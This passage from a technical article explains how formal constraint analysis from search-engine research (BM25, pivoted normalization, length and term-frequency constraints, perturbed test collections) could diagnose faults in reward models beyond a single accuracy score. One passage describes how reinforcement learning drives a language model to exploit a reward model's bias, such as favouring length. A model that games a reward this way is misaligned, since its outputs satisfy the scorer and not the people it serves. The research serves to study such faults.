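# Formal constraint checking as a way to diagnose reward models

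## Ranking functions, reward models and the limits of an accuracy score

Formal constraint checking is a way to find faults in a function that scores texts. An analyst writes down conditions that any reasonable score should meet, then proves or tests where the function breaks them. The method comes from information retrieval (IR), the study of search engines, where *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004) applied it to the formulas that rank documents. One of the paper's conditions is that if two documents are equally long, the one that contains the search word more often should score higher.

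A reward model also scores texts. It is a learned function that rates a language model's responses to prompts, and developers use the ratings to train the language model or to pick the best of several drafts. They usually judge a reward model by a single accuracy score, the share of test pairs in which it rates the better response higher. Developers can tell from this score how often the model errs, but they learn little about why.

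### Scoring documents for a query

A retrieval function f(d, q) takes a document d and a query q and returns a score that the search engine uses to rank the documents. The classical functions ignore word order and combine three quantities. Term frequency, c(w, d), is the number of times a query word w occurs in the document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a weight that is higher for words that appear in fewer documents in the collection. Document length, |d|, matters because a long document has more chances to match a query word by accident, so most functions lower the scores of long documents.

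BM25, a formula from the 1990s, combines the three. According to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), many academic and commercial systems still start from it. For each query word that occurs in the document, BM25 adds

idf(w) · c(w, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ c(w, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avdl) ]

where avdl is the average document length, k₁ and b are constants that the engineer sets, and idf(w) is the logarithm of (N − df(w) + 0.5) / (df(w) + 0.5), with N the number of documents in the collection and df(w) the number that contain w.

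In an invented collection of a million documents, 1,000 contain "insulin" and 50,000 contain "storage". For the query "insulin storage", the IDF weights are about 6.9 for "insulin" and 2.9 for "storage". With the ordinary settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one mention of "insulin" in a document of average length adds 6.9 to the score. A second mention adds another 2.6, and the eleventh adds only 0.13. In a document twice the average length, the first mention adds 4.9.

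The rules of thumb "reward matches" and "discount length" can conflict. A long document with many matches can rank below a short one with few, and the rules do not specify when it should. Fang, Tao and Zhai wrote their constraints to regulate such conflicts.

BM25 is also limited to matching identical words. In the survey's example, a searcher types "tragic love story" but the text has "star-crossed lovers". Neural rankers avoid this problem by using a network that works on learned representations of the words. As a result, nobody can tell from a formula how such a ranker treats length or repetition.

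IR researchers compare ranking functions on test collections, which are sets of queries with human judgments of which documents are relevant. Three measures recur:

- Mean average precision (MAP) takes, at the rank of each relevant document, the share of documents so far that are relevant, averages these shares over all the relevant documents for the query (a missed one counts as zero), and then averages over queries.
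- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document.
- Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up graded relevance with a discount for lower ranks, and divides by the total that a perfect ordering would earn.

All three are averaged over queries, and the survey warns that the average can hide large differences between queries. In *Diagnostic Evaluation of Information Retrieval Models*, Fang, Tao and Zhai describe a problem that matters more here. The best retrieval functions of their day had similar MAP once tuned, although their formulas differed and they tended to return different results for the same query. MAP alone gave researchers "little explanation" of what each function did badly.

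### Scoring responses to a prompt

A reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it on examples rather than writing its formula by hand. To collect the examples, they show people a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. Each judgment becomes a triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. In some datasets, the choice comes from another language model or an automatic check.

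Training then fits the scores to the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. For each triple, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

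The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth, and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held out from training, its calibration and its effects in use. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cautions that the labels are judgments made under time pressure and particular instructions. Two sensible annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer, a habit the reward model can learn.

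Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score; the language model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the language model. In the form that Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, write down, the training looks for the model that maximises

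average of r(x, y) − β · KL

where the average runs over prompts and over the model's own responses. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's behaviour has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting.

Some reward models return something other than a bare score. Generative reward models write out a judgment, sometimes with reasons or a list of criteria, and may only name the better of two responses. Implicit reward models are language models trained directly on preference pairs, and one can compute a score from their probabilities. The same benchmarks cover all these kinds because any of them can choose between two responses.

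### RewardBench and its successors

Before 2024, developers mostly tested a reward model on held-out pairs from the same kind of data it was trained on. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, note that accuracy on such sets reaches at most 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagree with each other. Their benchmark instead uses pairs in which one response is worse for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. It has 2,985 prompts in four groups, Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. Random guessing would give 50%. The final score also includes older preference test sets at half weight. The best of the early models scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard, where many of the rejected responses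 look polished but answer a slightly different question.

Scores on the original RewardBench soon climbed into the nineties. In response, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 harder prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points or more below their results on the original benchmark. The best model in their table averaged 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% on detecting off-topic responses and 66.3% on checking precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

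The sixth domain, Ties, instead uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This criterion is already close to a formal constraint, since it specifies how a set of scores should relate to one another.

The 2026 benchmarks extend the format to new material. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) applies it to the multi-step records that software agents produce. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for a particular style, so the right response depends on the reader. None of the 24 reward models they tested scored above 69.97% on pairs or 49.27% on picking the best of four responses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), published in October, still uses pairwise accuracy as its primary measure.

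The top score on RewardBench 2 has barely risen. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for a system that consults written criteria and runs checks before it judges. The best conventional reward model in its comparison was still the one that scored 84.1. That model does far worse on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a judge ranks responses by how well they follow instructions. Its rankings there have an average correlation of 0.133 with the reference rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

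### Equal accuracy, different faults

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly equal scores on the original RewardBench for two models with different strengths. FARE-Qwen3-8B scores 85.5% overall, with 70.7% on Chat Hard and 89.2% on Reasoning. The paper's own smaller model scores 85.3% overall, with 82.3% on Chat Hard and 80.0% on Reasoning. A third model scores 93.8% on RewardBench but only 67.3% on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to detect models that are misled by style. On RM-Bench's code and mathematics questions, it scores only a few points above guessing.

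Breaking the score down by subject can show a developer that a model is weak on Chat Hard, but the developer still has to find out what in those responses misled it. An invented example shows how much a score can hide. Suppose two crude scorers are tested on the same 100 pairs of responses. Scorer A counts words and prefers the longer response. Scorer B prefers the more confident wording.

| Number of pairs | The better response is | Scorer A (length) | Scorer B (confidence) |
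|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | longer and more confident | right | right |
| 20 | longer and more hesitant | right | wrong |
| 20 | shorter and more confident | wrong | right |

Both scorers are 80% accurate, though neither uses the meaning of the responses. A third scorer that judged every response by its meaning but made a random error on one pair in five would also be 80% accurate. Breaking accuracy down by subject would not distinguish the three either if long and confident responses were spread evenly across subjects.

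Two small edits would distinguish reward model A from reward model B. Adding an empty sentence to a response raises only A's score, while changing "probably" to "certainly" where the evidence supports only "probably" raises only B's. Neither edit improves the response, so the tester knows that a higher score is a fault without asking anyone to compare the two versions. To correct these faults, A needs training pairs in which the shorter response is preferred, and B needs pairs in which the response that expresses justified doubt is preferred.

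IR researchers had the same problem with MAP, and their remedy may work here too, since ranking functions and reward models both map a request and a text to a number. In Jin and colleagues' detailed account of the parallel, the prompt corresponds to the query, the set of all possible responses to the document collection, the language model to the retriever that fetches candidates, and the reward model to the reranker, which scores the candidates more slowly and carefully to put them in order. Best-of-n sampling then works like a small search engine. The training data can also look alike, since many neural rankers learn from triples of a query, a relevant document and an irrelevant one. Jin and colleagues used the parallel to borrow training methods from IR, and it may be possible to borrow the audit as well.

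A ranking function orders texts that already exist, most of them written by people who gave no thought to the function (web authors who write for search engines are a partial exception). If it overrates some odd kind of document, the harm is limited by how many such documents the collection holds. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. If scorer A selects the response, the user gets the longest of n drafts, but no draft is longer than the language model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning removes this limit because it trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. With scorer A, the language model learns to write longer and longer responses, held back only by the KL penalty, until they are unlike anything in the 100 test pairs. A fault that affects one text in a thousand at the time of the test can therefore affect most responses by the end of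 training.

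## Proving whether a ranking formula satisfies a constraint

When a ranking function is a short formula, an analyst can use algebra to look for its faults before running any queries. IR researchers call this constraint analysis. The analyst puts the word counts and lengths of the two documents described by a constraint into the formula and works out when the required inequality holds. It may hold always, only for certain words, or only when a constant in the formula is within some range. Conditional results are more useful because the analyst can use them to predict which queries or settings will give bad rankings, then test the prediction on a test collection.

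### The six constraints

In 2004, Fang and colleagues defined six constraints based on what effective ranking formulas had in common. Below, w is a word in the query q, and the other symbols are those of the BM25 formula.

- TFC1, the first term frequency constraint. Let q contain only w. If |d₁| = |d₂| and c(w, d₁) > c(w, d₂), then f(d₁, q) > f(d₂, q). Of two equally long documents, the one with more matches scores higher.
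- TFC2. Let q contain only w, and let three equally long documents contain it n, n + 1 and n + 2 times, with n at least 1. Then f(d₂, q) − f(d₁, q) > f(d₃, q) − f(d₂, q). Each further match adds less than the one before.
- TDC, the term discrimination constraint. Let q contain w₁ and w₂, with |d₁| = |d₂| and the same total number of matches in both documents. If idf(w₁) ≥ idf(w₂) and c(w₁, d₁) ≥ c(w₁, d₂), then f(d₁, q) ≥ f(d₂, q). For a fixed number of matches, matches on the rarer word count for more.
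- LNC1, the first length normalization constraint. If d₂ is d₁ plus one word that is not in the query, then f(d₁, q) ≥ f(d₂, q). Padding never helps.
- LNC2. If, for some k > 1, |d₁| = k · |d₂| and c(w, d₁) = k · c(w, d₂) for every word w, then f(d₁, q) ≥ f(d₂, q). Pasting a document together with copies of itself never hurts.
- TF-LNC. Let q contain only w. If c(w, d₁) > c(w, d₂) and |d₁| = |d₂| + c(w, d₁) − c(w, d₂), then f(d₁, q) > f(d₂, q). A document that grows only by gaining matches scores higher.

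LNC1 makes a formula lower the scores of long documents, while LNC2 and TF-LNC keep it from lowering them too much. Fang and colleagues deliberately ignored redundancy in LNC2, even though readers don't want to read the same text twice. A document joined to a copy of itself has the same mixture of words as the original, so any drop in its score comes from the length penalty alone.

Fang and colleagues call the constraints "necessary, but not necessarily sufficient". A violation is a reason to expect poor rankings, but a formula that satisfies all six can still rank badly. Their 2011 article showed that TFC1 follows from LNC1 and TF-LNC together, correcting their earlier claim that none of the six follows from another. Suppose we add occurrences of the query word to the document with fewer matches until it has as many as the other. By TF-LNC, its score rises. If we then delete the same number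 of other words to restore the original length, LNC1 ensures that the score does not fall. They kept TFC1 because it is the most intuitive of the set, and added a seventh constraint, TFC3. Under TFC3, if two query words are equally rare and two equally long documents have the same total number of matches, a document that contains both words must outscore one that contains only the first.

### A limit on the length penalty

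Pivoted normalization is one of the best formulas from the vector space tradition, in which queries and documents are lists of word weights. For each query word that occurs in the document, it adds

c(w, q) · ln( (N + 1) / df(w) ) · T / L

The numerator, T = 1 + ln(1 + ln c(w, d)), grows slowly with the number of matches. The denominator, L = 1 − s + s · |d| / avdl, is the length penalty, and the engineer sets its strength with s, a number between 0 and 1. The formula satisfies TFC1, TFC2 and LNC1 for every value of s, but checking LNC2 requires more steps.

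Let d₁ consist of k copies of d₂. The query count c(w, q) and the IDF factor are the same for both documents, so they cancel. Write tf₂ = 1 + ln(1 + ln c(w, d₂)) for the original's numerator and tf₁ = 1 + ln(1 + ln(k · c(w, d₂))) for the copy's. Now suppose that the original has average length, |d₂| = avdl. Its denominator is then 1 − s + s = 1, and the copy's is 1 − s + sk = 1 + s(k − 1). LNC2 requires

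tf₁ / (1 + s(k − 1)) ≥ tf₂

which rearranges to

s ≤ (1 / (k − 1)) · (tf₁ / tf₂ − 1)

For a word that occurs once in the original, tf₂ = 1. With k = 2, tf₁ = 1 + ln(1 + ln 2) ≈ 1.53, so s may be at most 0.53. The limit tightens quickly for more matches or more copies:

| Matches in the original | Largest s for 2 copies | for 3 copies | for 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
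| 5 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The formula violates LNC2 because the double logarithm makes the numerator grow too slowly. Ten copies of a document contain ten times as many matches, but the numerator only about doubles, while the penalty grows in proportion to length. The score therefore approaches zero as the number of copies, k, increases, so no positive s satisfies LNC2 for every k. With s = 0.2 and one match, six copies still pass and seven fail. From this analysis, Fang and colleagues derived a rough rule that s should stay below 0.4 and predicted that larger values would hurt performance.

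The tests used seven collections built from the material of TREC, a long-running series of evaluation conferences for search. Five of them hold, respectively, news articles (AP), technical reports (DOE), government documents (FR), a mixture of these three, and web pages. The other two are the general-purpose sets from two years of TREC. Each collection has between 165,000 and 528,000 documents, and the average document length ranges from 117 to 1,338 words. There were four types of query: a short keyword title, a long list of keywords, a one-sentence description, and a description of several sentences. Only four of the collections had long keyword lists, which leaves 25 combinations of collection and query type.

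The best s lay between 0.01 and 0.3 in all 25 cases, and average precision fell badly when s was large. This confirms the direction of the prediction, but LNC2 alone can't be used to find the best value. Setting s to 0.3 breaks LNC2 for a word that occurs twice. Setting s to 0 would satisfy LNC2 for every document, but only by switching off the length penalty, which no one recommends.

The same analysis gave no such limit on b, the constant that controls the length penalty in BM25. Fang and colleagues therefore expected BM25 to be less sensitive to b than pivoted normalization is to its own constant, and this held on the news collection.

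### Common words in long queries

BM25 (which the 2004 paper calls Okapi) violates the constraints because its IDF weight turns negative when a word occurs in more than half the documents. A word found in 90% of them gets a weight of about −2.2. If a query contains such a word, each occurrence in a document lowers that document's score, which violates TFC1. Adding non-query words to the document makes the penalty smaller and so raises the score, which violates LNC1. TFC2, LNC2 and TF-LNC also fail when the weight is negative.

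Keyword queries rarely contain words that common, but queries written in full sentences contain many of them. Fang and colleagues therefore predicted that BM25 would do as well as competing formulas on keyword queries and worse on verbose ones. To fix this, they proposed replacing BM25's IDF part with the one from pivoted normalization, ln((N + 1) / df(w)), which is always positive and gives a word found in 90% of documents a weight of about 0.1.

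| Collection and query type | Original BM25 | Modified BM25 | Pivoted normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, long verbose | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Technical reports, long verbose | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Web, long verbose | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| News, short verbose | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| News, short keyword | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The figures are average precision with each formula at its best setting. The gains on verbose queries were significant, with every p-value below 0.013 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a test for paired results. On keyword queries, no figure changed by more than 0.01. The keyword result matters as much as the verbose one, because a change that improved every kind of query might have worked for reasons unrelated to the constraints. Here the gains were almost entirely on verbose queries, where the algebra had located the violation.

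The gain would have been smaller, however, if Fang and colleagues had removed stop words such as "the" and "of" before scoring, because the negative weights would then have done much less damage. They kept the stop words partly to avoid adding another setting to the experiment. Researchers had already discussed the negative weights in print in 1997, but the analysis also showed which desirable properties the weights destroy and for which queries.

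In 2011 Fang and colleagues did the same analysis for PL2, a formula that scores a word by how far its frequency in a document departs from chance. PL2 violates the term frequency constraints for words that occur, on average, about once or more per document. Their modified version ignores those words. On long verbose queries, it raised average precision from 0.24 to 0.29 on the news collection and from 0.09 to 0.27 on the web collection. Results on keyword queries stayed the same.

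### Very long documents

The modified BM25 satisfies all seven of the 2011 constraints, so finding further flaws in it through constraint analysis required a new constraint. In *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, Lv and Zhai (2011) found the basis for one by comparing how often BM25 retrieved documents of each length from a web collection with how often such documents were relevant. BM25 retrieved very long documents much less often than their relevance warranted.

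The formula explains why. As |d| grows, the contribution of a matched word shrinks towards zero, which is also what a document gets for not containing the word at all. Lv and Zhai wrote two constraints to keep these cases apart:

- LB1. Two documents tie on a query. Add to the query a new word that occurs in d₂ and not in d₁. Then d₂ must score higher, whatever the lengths.
- LB2. The query has two equally rare words, and two documents tie, each containing only the first word. In d₁, replace a word outside the query with another occurrence of the first query word. In d₂, replace one with the second query word. Then d₂ must score higher.

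Their example for LB2 is the query "computer virus". If two documents mention computers but not viruses, adding "virus" to one should raise its score more than adding another "computer" to the other, because the document with both words is more likely to be about computer viruses.

BM25 always satisfies LB1, but LB2 holds only up to a certain length. Suppose d₁ has average length and contains the first word once. With k₁ = 1.2, a second occurrence adds k₁ / (k₁ + 2) = 0.375 times the IDF. The first occurrence of the other word in d₂ adds (k₁ + 1) / (k₁(1 − b + b · |d₂| / avdl) + 1) times the same IDF. The second quantity is larger only if

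|d₂| < ( (2k₁ + 2) / (k₁² · b) + 1 ) · avdl

With the usual b = 0.75, this comes to about 5.1 times the average length. In a document six times the average length, the first "virus" adds 0.33 times the IDF, which is less than the second "computer" adds.

Lv and Zhai repaired the formula by adding a constant δ to the fraction that BM25 multiplies by the IDF, for every query word the document contains. Each matching word then adds at least δ times its IDF to the score, however long the document is, and LB2 holds without conditions if δ is at least k₁ / (k₁ + 2). Because δ does not depend on the document, adding it does not change whether the formula satisfies the earlier constraints. They called the result BM25+ and found that δ = 1 works well as a default.

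All constants were tuned on one half of the queries and tested on the other. Mean average precision (MAP) on verbose queries rose from 0.1745 to 0.1850 on WT10G, a collection of 1.7 million web pages, and from 0.2234 to 0.2336 on a collection of 25 million pages. The increase on news, from 0.2260 to 0.2274, was not significant. News articles vary much less in length, so fewer of them are long enough to break the constraint.

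The length limit also explains why the repair helped more on WT10G for verbose queries (6%) than for short ones (4%). The best BM25 settings were b = 0.3 and k₁ = 1.0 for short queries and b = 0.6 and k₁ = 2.0 for verbose ones. With these settings, the inequality gives limits of about 14 times the average document length for short queries and 3.5 times for verbose ones, so violations begin at much shorter documents when the query is verbose.

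Pivoted normalization also violates LB2, but the same repair barely changed its results. MAP on WT10G went from 0.1870 to 0.1869 for short queries and stayed at 0.1493 for verbose ones. Lv and Zhai had expected this because, with the best s at 0.05, the violation starts only at documents about 19 times the average length. The limit derived in the proof therefore helps show which formula is worth repairing, which a yes-or-no result on LB2 would not.

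They also found a mistake in an earlier proof. Fang and colleagues had tested TFC1 on the modified PL2 by checking that its slope with respect to term frequency is positive, which would mean that more matches always raise the score. But the formula jumps at zero, because a document without the word scores 0, while a very long document that contains it once can score below 0. TFC1 can therefore fail between no match and one match, even though the slope is positive everywhere they checked. Proofs of this kind need to cover such edge cases.

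### When every formula fails

In 2004, Fang and colleagues tested pivoted normalization, BM25 and Dirichlet prior smoothing. They found that all three formulas satisfied the original TDC only under certain conditions, a result they called "surprising". Dirichlet prior smoothing ranks a document by how probable the query would be if someone drew its words from the document, adjusted using word frequencies across the whole collection. Fang and colleagues suggested that formulas meeting every constraint would presumably perform better.

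No such improvement was possible for formulas like these. For example, a query may have two equally rare words, and two documents of equal length may both contain them. Document A contains one word three times and the other once, and document B contains each word twice. TDC applies, since it allows equal IDF, and it requires A to score at least as high as B. But A has a third occurrence of one word where B has a second occurrence of the other, and under TFC2 a third occurrence adds less than a second. A formula that sums the contributions of the query words and treats equally rare words alike, as all three do, must therefore score A lower than B if it satisfies TFC2, which violates TDC. The same conflict arises when one word is only slightly rarer than the other. Fang and colleagues had checked whether any one of their constraints implied another, which does not show whether all of them can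 be satisfied together.

An example from Fang and colleagues shows that the constraint as worded in 2004 should give way to the other one. For the query "SVM tutorial" (an SVM, or support vector machine, is a machine-learning method), the 2004 wording requires a document with 99 occurrences of "SVM" and one of "tutorial" to rank above a document with 50 of each. Hardly anyone who typed that query would agree with that ranking. At average document length and k₁ = 1.2, BM25 breaks the constraint and gives the better ranking, with the balanced document first, unless the IDF of "SVM" is at least about 45 times that of "tutorial".

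The 2011 article therefore replaced TDC with a weaker version. This version is essentially the basic case of M-TDC, a modified constraint from *Gravitation-based model for information retrieval* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2005), which derives ranking formulas by analogy with physics. Suppose we add to a document D either a text whose only query word is q₁ or an equally long text whose only query word is q₂. If q₁ is the rarer word, adding the first text must produce the higher score. According to the article, pivoted normalization, Dirichlet and BM25 all satisfy this version, and only PL2 still needs a condition.

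The new wording is still too strong if D may be any document. Suppose D already contains "SVM" 99 times and doesn't contain "tutorial". BM25 rightly adds far more to the score for a first "tutorial" than for a hundredth "SVM", even though "SVM" is the rarer word. The constraint is safe when D contains the rarer word no more often than the more common one. Fang and colleagues attach this condition to another constraint they derive from TDC, but not to TDC itself. Most of the difficulty in writing a constraint is in the precondition, and here two attempts by specialists both allow cases where the opposite ranking is better.

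The flawed 2004 TDC made a correct prediction about µ, the constant that sets how much the Dirichlet formula relies on the whole collection. It implied that µ should be at least about the average document length, and the best values in the experiments were all larger. On the news collection, where the average length is 454 words, they ranged from 2,000 to 8,000. The 2011 analysis drops this lower limit because the weaker constraint no longer implies it. A correct prediction is therefore modest evidence for the constraint behind it, especially when the prediction is as loose as "larger than a few hundred".

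A constraint can be right even when every good formula breaks it, as LB1 and LB2 show. *Axiomatic Analysis and Optimization of Information Retrieval Models* (Zhai and Fang, 2013), a tutorial on the method, lists the same four formulas against these two constraints, and none satisfies both. Three tests showed that the fault lay in the formulas. First, relevance judgments showed, independently of any constraint, that BM25 was missing long documents that people had marked as relevant. Second, BM25+ satisfies both new constraints together with the old ones, so the constraints are compatible. Third, repairing the violation improved the rankings, mostly in the collections and query types where the algebra had located the violation. The 2004 TDC fails the second test outright, and its own example contradicts it.

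A constraint is safer to use for judging formulas if it has been tested first. Clinchant and Gaussier (2011), in *Is document frequency important for PRF?*, ran such a test for pseudo-relevance feedback, in which a search engine adds words from its own top results to the query. They proposed that a word should get more weight if it occurs in more of those results. They validated this constraint in experiments with an oracle before using it to analyse existing feedback methods, and found that one of the methods violated it.

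Fang and colleagues could validate their constraints less cleanly because they had drawn them from formulas already known to work, so it would not be surprising if those formulas mostly passed. Goswami, Gaussier and Amini (2015) avoided this problem in *Study of Heuristic IR Constraints Under Function Discovery Framework* by having a program generate formulas from a small grammar, without regard to traditional formulas. They sorted the formulas by three conditions: the score rises with term frequency, each further occurrence raises it by less, and it falls as a word becomes more common in the collection. Then they drew ten random samples of 100 formulas from each group and ran them on six sets of queries. Formulas that met all three conditions had the highest MAP on average, those that met none had the lowest, and those that met exactly one came in between. The second condition, diminishing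 returns, is the idea behind TFC2 and helped most on four of the six sets.

The third condition states the core of TDC, that a match on a rarer word is worth more, other things being equal. It passes this test, although the more elaborate 2004 version fails on the "SVM tutorial" query. Zhai and Fang present the two versions of TDC as examples of weak and strong constraints. A strong constraint rules out more formulas and so can diagnose more, but it is also more likely to be false in some cases. They listed how to evaluate a constraint as an open problem. They also thought researchers might one day prove impossibility theorems showing that some sets of desirable constraints cannot all hold, and the conflict between TFC2 and the first version of TDC is a small theorem of this kind.

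Fang and colleagues point out two further limits of constraint analysis. It cannot rank two formulas that satisfy the same constraints, and the algebra is too hard for some formulas. They therefore also ran the same formulas on collections whose documents they had altered in controlled ways. A reward model is far too complex for this algebra, since its score is computed by a network with millions or billions of weights. Proofs are still possible for the rule that training uses to combine people's preferences, but an auditor has to run tests to check the scores themselves.

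## Testing constraints on collections of texts

If analysts cannot work through a scorer's formula, they can still give it texts and compare the scores. IR researchers have done this in two ways. Fang and colleagues altered whole test collections, for instance by lengthening every document, and measured how much the rankings got worse. Researchers at Delft University of Technology later searched ordinary collections for texts that already met a constraint's precondition, and counted how often a ranker put them in the required order. Both methods use only the scorer's output, so they work on both neural networks and BM25. However, the texts in a test may also differ in ways the constraint does not cover, so a wrong order can have more than one cause.

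### Changing documents without changing their relevance

New relevance judgments take a lot of work, so Fang and colleagues kept the queries of existing test collections and looked for changes to the documents that would leave the old judgments valid. They followed the TREC rule that a document is relevant if any part of it is. Under this rule, adding meaningless words to a relevant document or joining it with copies of itself leaves it relevant. Deleting words is unsafe because they may be the ones that made the document relevant.

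All the changes come from five operators: adding a word, deleting a word, adding a document, deleting a document, and joining documents together. A setting K controls the size of the change. Each test raises K step by step and records MAP at every step, which gives a curve. Fang and colleagues reduced the curve to one number:

performance ratio = area under the curve / area under a horizontal line through the curve's first point

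If MAP starts at 0.20 and falls in a straight line to 0.10, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the change did no harm on average, and a ratio above 1 means the rankings improved.

There are three groups of tests:

- The length tests copy documents. LV1 copies short documents more often than long ones, until every document has a million words. LV2 copies long documents more often, which widens the differences in length. LV3 copies every document the same number of times.
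- The noise test, TN, adds meaningless words, either the same number to every document or a number in proportion to its length.
- The term-growth tests add more occurrences of query words to documents that already contain them. TG1 does this for one query word chosen at random, TG2 for all but one, and TG3 for all of them.

A high ratio is better in all of these tests except LV1. LV1 makes all documents equally long, which removes any benefit a function got from its length penalty, so a large drop suggests that the penalty was useful. LV3 is the experimental counterpart of LNC2, the constraint on copied documents, and TN is the counterpart of LNC1, the constraint on padding.

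### Equal precision, unequal ratios

Fang and colleagues tested the four functions from their constraint analysis on six collections with short keyword queries. The table shows each function's average precision on TREC-7 at its best setting. The other columns are performance ratios, and those for LV3 are averages over the six collections.

| Function | Average precision, TREC-7 | All documents copied (LV3) | Only relevant documents copied | Same amount of noise in each document |
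|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivoted normalization | 0.176 | 0.850 | 0.17 | 0.940 |
| BM25 | 0.186 | 0.927 | 2.09 | 0.932 |
| Dirichlet | 0.186 | 0.826 | 1.19 | 0.896 |
| PL2 | 0.183 | 0.928 | 1.99 | 0.882 |

The functions had nearly the same average precision, but LV3 split them into two pairs. BM25 had a better LV3 ratio than Dirichlet on all six collections and than pivoted normalization on four.

The formulas explain the gap. Copying every document ten times also makes the average document ten times as long, so |d| / avdl and the length penalty in pivoted normalization stay the same. But the reward for extra matches shrinks. Five matches are worth 96% more than one in the original collection, but only 18% more after the copying, when they become fifty and ten. Length therefore affects the ranking more. In BM25, length matters less after the copying. With the ordinary settings, a document of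 twice the average length that contains the query word once originally scores 29% below an average-length document that also contains it once. After the copying, it scores only 7% below.

Pivoted normalization's rankings became much worse whether only the relevant documents were lengthened by repeating their text (a ratio of 0.17) or only the non-relevant ones (0.11). Fang and colleagues count a low ratio in the non-relevant case as a good sign, because a function that penalised length too harshly would have pushed the lengthened documents down. But the low ratio could also come from the change in average document length. Nearly all documents in a collection are non-relevant to a given query, so lengthening them raises the average almost as much as it raises their own length. Their length penalty therefore barely changes while their matches multiply. Lengthening only the few relevant documents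 hardly changes the average, so they receive the full penalty. The ratio therefore depends on the rest of the collection as well as on how the function treats long documents.

The noise test has a similar complication. When the added noise was proportional to document length, pivoted normalization, BM25 and PL2 all had a ratio of exactly 1, because these functions use length only relative to the average. Dirichlet's ratio was 0.826 because its constant µ is a fixed number of words. Raising µ in proportion to the average length would make its ratio 1 too. The test detected a setting that no longer suited the collection, which is useful to know but is a smaller fault than a badly designed length penalty.

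A second test can help narrow down the cause of a problem found in a term-growth test. On TREC-7, Dirichlet's precision dropped steeply once the test had added more than about 1,000 occurrences of a single query word. The length penalty might have been pushing relevant documents down, or non-relevant documents might have been rising because they now repeated one word so often. Fang and colleagues ran the test again and then made all documents equally long. The drop remained, so they ruled out the length penalty and concluded that Dirichlet gives too much credit for repeating one query word, compared with matching several different ones. Their constraint analysis had not revealed this problem because Dirichlet satisfies all the term frequency constraints.

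The ratios are best used to compare functions within a single test, because the size of a ratio means little by itself. Fang and colleagues raised K until the functions clearly differed or K was "sufficiently large", and a curve that stops at a higher K usually gives a more extreme ratio.

### Repairs that followed from the tests

Based on these results, Fang and colleagues weakened the length penalty in pivoted normalization and Dirichlet by raising it to a power λ between 0 and 1. This change alone raised the LV3 ratio from 0.850 to 0.930 for pivoted normalization and from 0.826 to 0.906 for Dirichlet. They also replaced the part of each formula that counts matches with a weighted mixture of BM25's version, which favours documents with more distinct query words, and Dirichlet's, which favours a higher total number of matches. A constant α sets the weights.

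Average precision rose as well. With λ fixed at 0.7, α at 0.3 and the other constants at their defaults, pivoted normalization improved on all eight collections, by 3% to 28%. Dirichlet improved by 0.5% to 13%. The gains were largest on web pages and government documents, where length varies most and a better length penalty should help.

Two of the eight collections were not used in the diagnosis, so they are the fairest test. Pivoted normalization's score rose from 0.222 to 0.244 on one and from 0.170 to 0.193 on the other, gains of 10% and 14%. But the default s = 0.2 is too high for short keyword queries, where the best value was 0.05 or less on most collections. When Fang and colleagues tuned every constant in both versions of the formula, the gains on the two new collections were only 4% and 2%. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the formula less sensitive to a bad setting.

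They left BM25 and PL2 unrepaired because the parts of those formulas that handle matches, length and rarity are too entangled to change one at a time. A neural ranker has no such separate parts.

### Turning a constraint into test cases

Few researchers took up perturbed collections. Rennings's master's thesis, *Axiomatic Thinking in Neural IR* (2019), explains why they suit neural rankers poorly. BM25 ignores word order, so its scores don't depend on whether an altered document still reads as English, but a neural ranker may respond to the broken sentence instead of the changed word count. The method also needs relevance judgments, which are scarce.

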